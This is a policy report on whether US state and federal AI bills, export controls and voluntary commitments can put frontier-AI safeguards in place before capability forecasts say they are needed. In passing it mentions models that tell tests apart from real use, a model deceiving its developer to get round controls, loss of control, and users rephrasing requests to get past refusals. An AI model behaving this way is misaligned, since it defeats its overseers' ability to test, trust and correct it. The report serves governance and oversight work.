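# Can laws, export controls and company commitments deliver safeguards for advanced AI in time?

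## The proposed safeguards and the institutions that could impose them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many kinds of work, from drafting text to writing software and operating a computer, because it has learned patterns from very large amounts of data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. The companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. There are few of them. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the scientific evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed.

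Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed safeguards for frontier models. A safeguard is any rule, check or technical feature meant to prevent serious harm from these models. An institution must adopt each one before the harm occurs and keep it working afterwards.

Lawmakers must first settle which models a safeguard covers. Many use a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law applies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer and must provide transparency and incident reports. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, heavier duties such as a yearly audit begin only at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng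 and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) instead defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed number, because the boundary moves as models gain new tools and permissions. A capability definition goes out of date less quickly than a compute threshold but is harder to check, because someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it.

The harms at issue are misuse, malfunction and loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses a model for a harmful purpose. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill useful to attackers as well as defenders. In 2025 several developers added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Malfunction includes fabricated information, faulty code and bad advice. It matters more with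 agents because they act on their own, which leaves people less time to step in. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet pose this risk. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use, so testing could miss a dangerous capability, which weakens any safeguard that relies on tests.

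### Eight safeguards

In a published safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Pre-release review adds testing by a government or outside body before the public can use the model. Independent auditors examine the company more than the model, checking whether the developer follows its framework and the law.

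Reviewers could be government officials or independent organisations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. The MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations.

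Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority when something has gone seriously wrong, but they differ on what counts as an incident. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer, outside a planned test, to get round controls. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a federal draft published a month earlier had no such deception clause, though the state laws did. Unlike the state laws, that draft did not make actual harm a condition for reporting, so a near miss might have to be reported under the draft but not under state law.

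A halt power is legal authority to block, suspend or withdraw a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies. Such an order works on a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it does little against an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters ("weights") and nobody can recall the copies. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, so proposals for weight security require developers to protect the files from theft. A thief with the weights has the model and can remove many of its protections.

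Another safeguard is to limit the supply of chips, which restricts who can buy the specialised processors needed to train AI. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) trace the supply chain from chip designers through cloud companies and developers to users, and observe that interventions nearer the start are less targeted. A chip limit, for example, affects harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

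Limits on automated AI research would restrict how far AI systems may develop their own successors, or require people to keep overseeing that work. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Whitesides's own bill is more modest and would have CAISI monitor the trend toward automated AI development.

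### Four routes and four tests

A safeguard can reach a frontier developer by legislation, by executive power, by the company's own promise or through a technical measure.

Legislation binds everyone it covers and can create new duties, agencies and penalties. In the United States, it also raises the question of whether federal law should preempt, or override, state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined a power to halt unsafe models with preemption of state AI laws. None of the three December bills would preempt stronger state laws.

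Executive powers are those that a government already holds and can use without a new vote. The most important here are export controls, rules that forbid sending specified goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons without a licence. They are run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department. Officials have used them mainly to restrict chips, but they can also apply to models, and Anthropic had to withdraw two of its models because of them in June 2026.

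A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Most safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and the White House accord of September 2026 is also one.

Technical measures include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it and building controls into chips. Unlike laws and promises, these measures have to be engineered, and someone still has to require or choose them. Developers chose to add the extra protections introduced in 2025, though a statute could have required them. A measure can also fail after it is built. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on model safeguards have become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

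Whether any of this will deliver a working safeguard depends on capacity, incentives, enforcement and delivery time.

*Capacity* is whether the responsible body has the staff, money, expertise and methods to do the job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal draft for depending on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to develop. If preemption took effect first, state rules would disappear before federal ones could replace them. Other countries have similar gaps. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

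*Incentives* are the reasons decision-makers have to act or to hold back. Developers benefit from withholding information, and competition pushes them to put speed ahead of care. Politicians may benefit as much from a law that looks decisive as from one that works.

*Enforcement* covers who would notice a breach and what would happen next. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish the certainty of a penalty from its severity, and a heavy fine deters little if nobody can detect the offence. Safety frameworks are weak on enforcement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* notes that implementation can be mixed and that outsiders find the commitments hard to verify.

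*Delivery time* runs from the decision to seek a safeguard until it works in practice. It includes drafting, adoption, staffing and compliance, so it starts before a president or governor signs a bill and continues afterward. The July FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. Delivery time can also vary within a single statute. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

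### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Timing matters because the technology keeps advancing while institutions develop safeguards. Scholars call this mismatch in speed the pacing problem, and usually cite *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, a chapter by the American law professor Gary Marchant (2011). Marchant argued that technology was speeding up while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures often gridlocked, agencies taking ever longer to make rules, and court cases sometimes dragging on for years. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules at all.

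*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives an example of an obsolete rule from air pollution law. The US Congress tied a set of clean-up requirements to the ozone standard of the day, but the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard. Once the agency revised it, the requirements no longer made sense. A compute threshold fixed in a statute could fail in the same way.

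The business writer Larry Downes summarized the point as a "law of disruption", quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011): "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally."

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, summarises discussions in which participants complained that safety research lags behind AI capabilities and that an international standard for AI risk management took four to five years to write. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that they had to issue an early update because a yearly report could not keep up with the field.

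Still, the pacing problem has exceptions. Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 AI bills introduced by US state legislators in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, though these range from deepfakes to biased hiring software, so the total is weak evidence of action on frontier models. The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield argues that law can keep up, since it is itself a tool for managing change, but only if overhauling it begins now.

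Even a legislature able to act overnight would face a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Bengio and colleagues describe nearly the same problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

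Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma. Genus and Stirling, who quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect the remedies. He advised keeping several options open, preferring choices that people can correct later, and designing technology so that mistakes do less damage. His advice favours offering a model through the developer's own servers over publishing its weights, because only the first choice can be corrected later. It also favours creating a halt power before anyone knows exactly which model will require it.

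### The case against early rules

Some lawyers draw the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that lawmakers are far more likely to err by rushing than by waiting. They argue that a bad rule survives once companies have arranged their business around it, and that if it is adopted in a large market, it can spread elsewhere. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose health harms became clear only later. Dickinson and Frazier think compute thresholds already show the problem, since ordinary progress pushes more and more models past a threshold meant for a few, and raw computation may be a poor guide to danger.

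Some would rather leave most harms to the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, which can already hold a company liable for a defective product or a defamatory statement. If legislators insist on a statute, they recommend sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it, and sunrise clauses, which delay a rule until the agency can enforce it.

Dickinson and Frazier's point about capacity is hard to dismiss, because audits that no official can evaluate produce only the appearance of oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology, which wants federal rules to work, raises a similar concern. The common-law alternative is less convincing for the gravest harms, because courts mostly act after an injury, and damages cannot recover stolen model weights or undo an epidemic. Dickinson and Frazier themselves allow targeted, temporary statutes for novel systemic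 risks. Sunrise clauses also delay safeguards, because each condition that protects against premature enforcement takes time to meet. The dispute is therefore mainly about detailed, permanent duties. It matters much less for incident reporting or an emergency halt power, which a legislature can repeal if the danger fails to appear.

The table shows which routes could carry each safeguard at all, before any of the four tests, and what engineers would have to supply.

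| Safeguard | Legislation | Executive powers | Voluntary commitment | Technical part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | By request only | Yes | Capability tests |
| Pre-release review | Yes | Partly | Yes | Capability tests |
| Independent audit | Yes | By request only | Yes | Reliable records |
| Incident reporting | Yes | By request only | Yes | Monitoring and logs |
| Halt power | Yes | Yes, through export controls | No; a company can only promise to hold back its own model | A working shutdown mechanism |
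| Security of model weights | Yes | Partly | Yes | Access controls |
| Limits on chip supply | Yes | Yes, through BIS | Unlikely | Chip tracking |
| Limits on automated AI research | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Monitoring of research agents |

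## Working out the date by which a safeguard is needed

A safeguard is in time if it works before the event it is meant to prevent or control. To find the deadline for deciding on a safeguard, a planner chooses the event, estimates when it will happen and subtracts the time the safeguard takes to deliver. If a dangerous capability will probably appear in December 2028 and the safeguard takes 18 months to deliver, someone has to decide on it by June 2027.

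### Choosing the event

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a model that only the developer's own staff can use. The developer then releases the model, and later an open-weight model reaches the same level. Serious harm may occur at any point in this sequence. Each of these events sets a deadline for different safeguards.

| Event | What should already work | Who can see the event |
|---|---|---|
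| The capability appears inside a company | Security of model weights, limits on automated AI research, reporting of internal incidents | The developer and any outsiders it admits |
| The developer releases the model | Safety framework, pre-release review, halt power | Everyone |
| An open-weight model matches it | Defences outside the AI companies, such as repaired software | Anyone who tests the model |
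| The capability causes serious harm | Emergency powers and a channel for incident reports | Sometimes nobody at first |

Limits on chip supply have an even earlier deadline, because a developer needs the chips before it can train the model.

A capability's first appearance inside a company gives the most warning, but it is hard for outsiders to see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. A legal duty that begins when a capability first appears therefore needs officials or auditors with a right to look inside the company.

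A model's release is easy to observe, but the date when open-weight models match its capabilities also matters. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and the exact lag depends on the benchmark. If the lag is six months, a capability released in December 2026 would be free to download around June 2027. From then on, neither a power to order a halt nor the original developer's monitoring would contain it. With a three-month lag, the date would be March 2027, and if the weights were stolen, there would be no lag.

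Some deadlines have already passed. For example, safeguards against the biological misuse that worried developers in 2025 are needed now. Forecasts matter more for capabilities that AI doesn't yet have, especially the ability to automate AI research.

### Task time horizons

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which expresses a task's difficulty as the time a human expert needs to finish it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve that relates the human time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to 50%.

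A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can replace someone for a working day, because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them, whereas ordinary jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge built up over years.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

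That is a doubling time of about 110 days. METR's earlier *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The new figure confirms that progress is faster than the long-run trend, but doesn't show that it sped up further in 2026. Part of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same.

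The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The November version added longer tasks.

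The bigger doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to other work. The November update also included tasks that need judgment, and the models did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

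In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based projections with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI observed and 41 times the one Google observed. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

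How much this matters depends on the harm. Someone trying to break into a computer system knows at once whether the attack worked, so cyberattacks resemble METR's checkable tasks in a way that choosing a new research direction does not. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of when cyber safeguards will be needed than of when limits on automated AI research will be.

### The acceleration in pretraining loss

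Another measure is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is the size of its prediction errors on text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of the company's own code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, after a break in February 2026. If the faster rate lasts, any deadline that planners based on the earlier trend is too late.

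A date read straight off this line could be wrong, partly because the steep part covers less than a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI itself calls the sample of text small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation and takes the data as further evidence of acceleration.

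In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the steep fall. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released a model that incorporated two years of research at once. If this is right, much of the fall comes from OpenAI catching up, and it should slow once OpenAI has used the backlog.

Loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, so a deadline based on loss alone can miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. The difference was greater on METR's tasks, where GPT-4o had a time horizon of about five minutes and o3 had one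 of two hours.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Loss broke from its trend, but two broad capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that this happened because models differ in how well they use a longer output to work through a problem. For now, the loss data are a good reason to prepare for faster progress, but they don't support predicting the particular month when a safeguard will be needed.

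Anthropic's chief science officer makes a similar distinction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool but lists drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit on development.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated the pace the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

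Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters, and several of his predictions were still too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

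Specialists who follow the data closely made the same mistake. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, though the estimate was rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast looked much too conservative.

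This record does not show that every early date is right. Todd's scorecard covers a short period and relies heavily on benchmarks, where progress has been fastest. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output, and Todd thinks his own forecast for AI companies' revenue may prove too high. Still, a planner who relies on the typical expert forecast should allow for the event happening sooner.

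### Forecasts for automated AI research

The earliest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. All of them now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their individual models give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

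The forecast changed a lot in a short time. In August the most bullish member of the group gave the event an even chance of happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the increase to AI. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating.

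That inference can be challenged, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle the question. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step, and that Anthropic made the same change a year later. If so, Anthropic's speed-up would be a one-time jump that had little to do with AI doing research.

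This would remove the reason to expect further acceleration, but it would not restore the old deadline. One of the AI Futures models extends the recent rate with no further speed-up and still reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. A stronger objection is that research needs the kind of judgment that AI models lacked in METR's November tests.

A slower forecast, by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, is that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. It comes from a February 2026 model listed in METR's *Notes*, which collects the organisation's informal research. Kwa built the model before the evidence from Anthropic appeared, and 99% automation is a somewhat different event, so the two forecasts disagree less than the five-year gap suggests. The gap still matters to a legislature, which could have time for ordinary procedure under the later forecast but need emergency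 action under the earlier one.

### If organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will be transformative but dispute the idea that capability determines when society feels the effects. They argue that people and organisations have to change how they work before a new capability has much effect, and that this change takes longer than building the model. Narayanan and Kapoor made the case at length in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

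If organizations adopt AI slowly, safeguards against harms that depend on wide adoption can come later. If a hospital takes five years to rebuild its procedures around AI, regulators have much of that time to observe mistakes and write detailed rules. AI's modest economic effects so far are consistent with slow adoption.

Slow adoption of AI elsewhere hardly delays the date by which AI companies need internal safeguards. A thief can steal model weights before any customer has used the model, and a developer can use its own systems for research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adapt. Misuse falls between these risks and those that depend on widespread adoption. An attacker may still need money, equipment and practical skill, but a small group can change its methods much faster than a large institution.

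Slow organisational change also delays safeguards, since governments have to hire evaluators and companies have to learn new procedures. Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad range of defences and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Resilience remains useful after a capability spreads to open-weight models, but it requires work by thousands of organisations, which is a reason to start early.

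### What a delay costs

If a measure of AI capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during the L months it takes to put a safeguard in place. For example, it grows fourfold if the safeguard takes 2d months. The table applies this formula to the current doubling time and to two of METR's earlier estimates.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months (November 2026) | Every 4.3 months (trend since 2023) | Every 6.4 months (trend since 2019) |
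|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 18 months | 32 | 18 | 7 |
| 36 months | 1,024 | 331 | 49 |

At the current rate, if a model can finish a one-week task now, its successor six months later could finish a three-week task. After 18 months, the task length would be 32 working weeks, and after 36 months, about 20 working years. Nobody could time human testers on a task that long, so the bottom row is more a calculation than a prediction.

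Growth by a factor of 32 does not make a model 32 times as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Danger may also increase suddenly when a model first becomes able to complete the last difficult step of an attack. Some safeguards become outdated faster than others. Tests designed for one generation of models may be useless for the next, while a duty to report stolen weights works the same way however capable the model is.

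The formula can also convert a disagreement about capability into months. If the true level differs from the measured one by a factor F, the date shifts by d × log₂F. ErnestScribbler's possible error of 2.3 times would shift the date by about four months at the current rate. Naam's gap of 33 times would shift it by about 18 months, or longer if real-world performance is growing more slowly, as he argues. Even a large error in the benchmark may therefore postpone the deadline by only a year or two.

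For limits on automated AI research, the choice of forecast matters more. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on January 1, 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028. That is after almost all the dates from the AI Futures models and more than three years before Kwa's. The bill's emergency halting orders would be available well before most of those dates. The end of 2027 is a sensible working deadline for halt powers, weight security and basic reporting from inside the companies, because recent forecasts have usually underestimated the pace of progress and an early halt power can be reversed. Detailed permanent rules for harms that depend on wide adoption can reasonably have a later deadline.

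## Passing a law in Congress or a US state

A bill on frontier models goes through seven stages before it protects anyone. A legislator drafts and introduces it. A committee debates and amends it in a session called a markup. Both chambers pass the same text, and the governor or president signs or vetoes it. The statute then takes effect on a set date, though officials may still have to write detailed rules, usually by publishing a proposal and answering public comments. Finally, companies do what the law requires, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident. The stages after signature matter as much as the votes for a planner whose working deadline is the end of 2027.

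### California's two attempts

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The state Senate passed it in May. In August an Assembly committee removed a planned state agency for frontier models, dropped criminal penalties for false statements, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

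The legislature approved the final text at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, and so might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He also asked a group of academics for advice, and they favoured transparency in their June 2025 report.

Wiener had already introduced a second bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Early versions dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added duties for frontier developers. By then, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), legislators in California and elsewhere had moved away from the most disputed parts of SB 1047, such as liability for developers. The July text still required outside audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before its final vote on September 13. Newsom signed the bill on September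 29, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists the other main duties. Developers must publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model, and they must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. No agency had to write rules beforehand, so the first duties could begin three months after the law was signed. In December 2025, before the law took effect, Anthropic published a framework written for it.

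SB 53's first requirements took effect about a year after the bill was introduced, but about 23 months after California began trying to regulate frontier models in February 2024. The veto of SB 1047 delayed audits more than any other requirement. They would have started in January 2026 under that bill, and the first audits under any state law are now due in 2028, in Illinois.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These systems should increase the supply of auditors, but SB 53 as signed did not require frontier developers to hire one.

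### New York and Illinois

New York legislators introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases, reduced the fines and brought most of the text into line with California's law. They also delayed the start date from 90 days after signature to January 1, 2027.

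| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to final vote | 7 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| Final vote to governor's decision | 1 month | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| Decision to first duty | Vetoed | 3 months | 12 months |
| Introduction to first duty | Never | 12 months | 22 months |
| Main losses on the way | State agency, criminal penalties, then the whole bill | Outside audits | Ban on dangerous releases, higher fines, early start |

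Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and its first duties begin about five months later, on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits start in 2028, about a year and a half after the law was signed.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. States have shown they can deliver these within one or two years. They have had much less success with powers over the models themselves. Newsom vetoed the shutdown requirement in California, and Hochul negotiated the release ban out of New York's bill.

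If a state introduced a bill in January 2027 and matched the pace of SB 53, the first duties would take effect in January 2028, just after the working deadline. At the pace of the RAISE Act, they would take effect in November 2028. The three existing laws are therefore likely to be the main state safeguards in force by the end of 2027, unless Congress overrides them.

### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks later, on July 23, they introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

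The June draft exempted any developer with gross revenue of $50 million or less, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. The July bill applied its basic duties to developers of any size, but it limited "catastrophic risk" to harm from a single incident, as the state laws do, so damage that builds up over many small incidents would not count.

Two stronger bills came after the November elections. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Beyer said in the announcement that they were still asking experts for changes (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan revised FRONTIER. Like the July bill, all three December bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce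 Department.

Two other proposals are less complete. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had not published the draft they were negotiating when Stan described it in September, and they were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress.

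| Proposal | Who tests | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Temporary orders by the Commerce Secretary | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER, December | Independent verifiers | Government may block dangerous models | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary may block release and issue emergency halt orders | Stronger laws survive |
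| MONITOR | Independent verifiers | No release without a licence | Stronger laws survive |
| Senate draft, September | In dispute | Government may block release; company may sue | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators who need no licence | Only if the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some; Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |

The main practical difference between the halt powers is who has to act first. MONITOR requires the developer to get approval, so slow officials delay the release, whereas under the other bills the model is released unless officials intervene in time. Licensing is therefore safer if the agency misses a danger, but it needs a competent agency from the first day, because an understaffed one would either delay harmless models or approve everything.

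The July version of FRONTIER set out its halt power in the most detail. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a licensed verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. After making a preliminary finding, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

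The same part of the bill would have provided the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have barred officials from using other powers, including export controls, on those grounds.

Anthropic's bill reverses the sequence, requiring the government to go to court before it can block a model. This need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so. But the government would need evidence, and the developer may hold most of it in the first hours of an emergency. The process works only if evaluators already have access to the developer's records.

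### When the federal duties would start

The start dates also differ. If the president had signed the July FRONTIER bill on January 1, 2027, officials would have had until June 30 to write the rules for frameworks and verifiers, and developers would have had until January 1, 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. Private verifiers could apply for licences only once the rules existed, so their first assessments might have come even later. The bill did not require new rules for the emergency orders.

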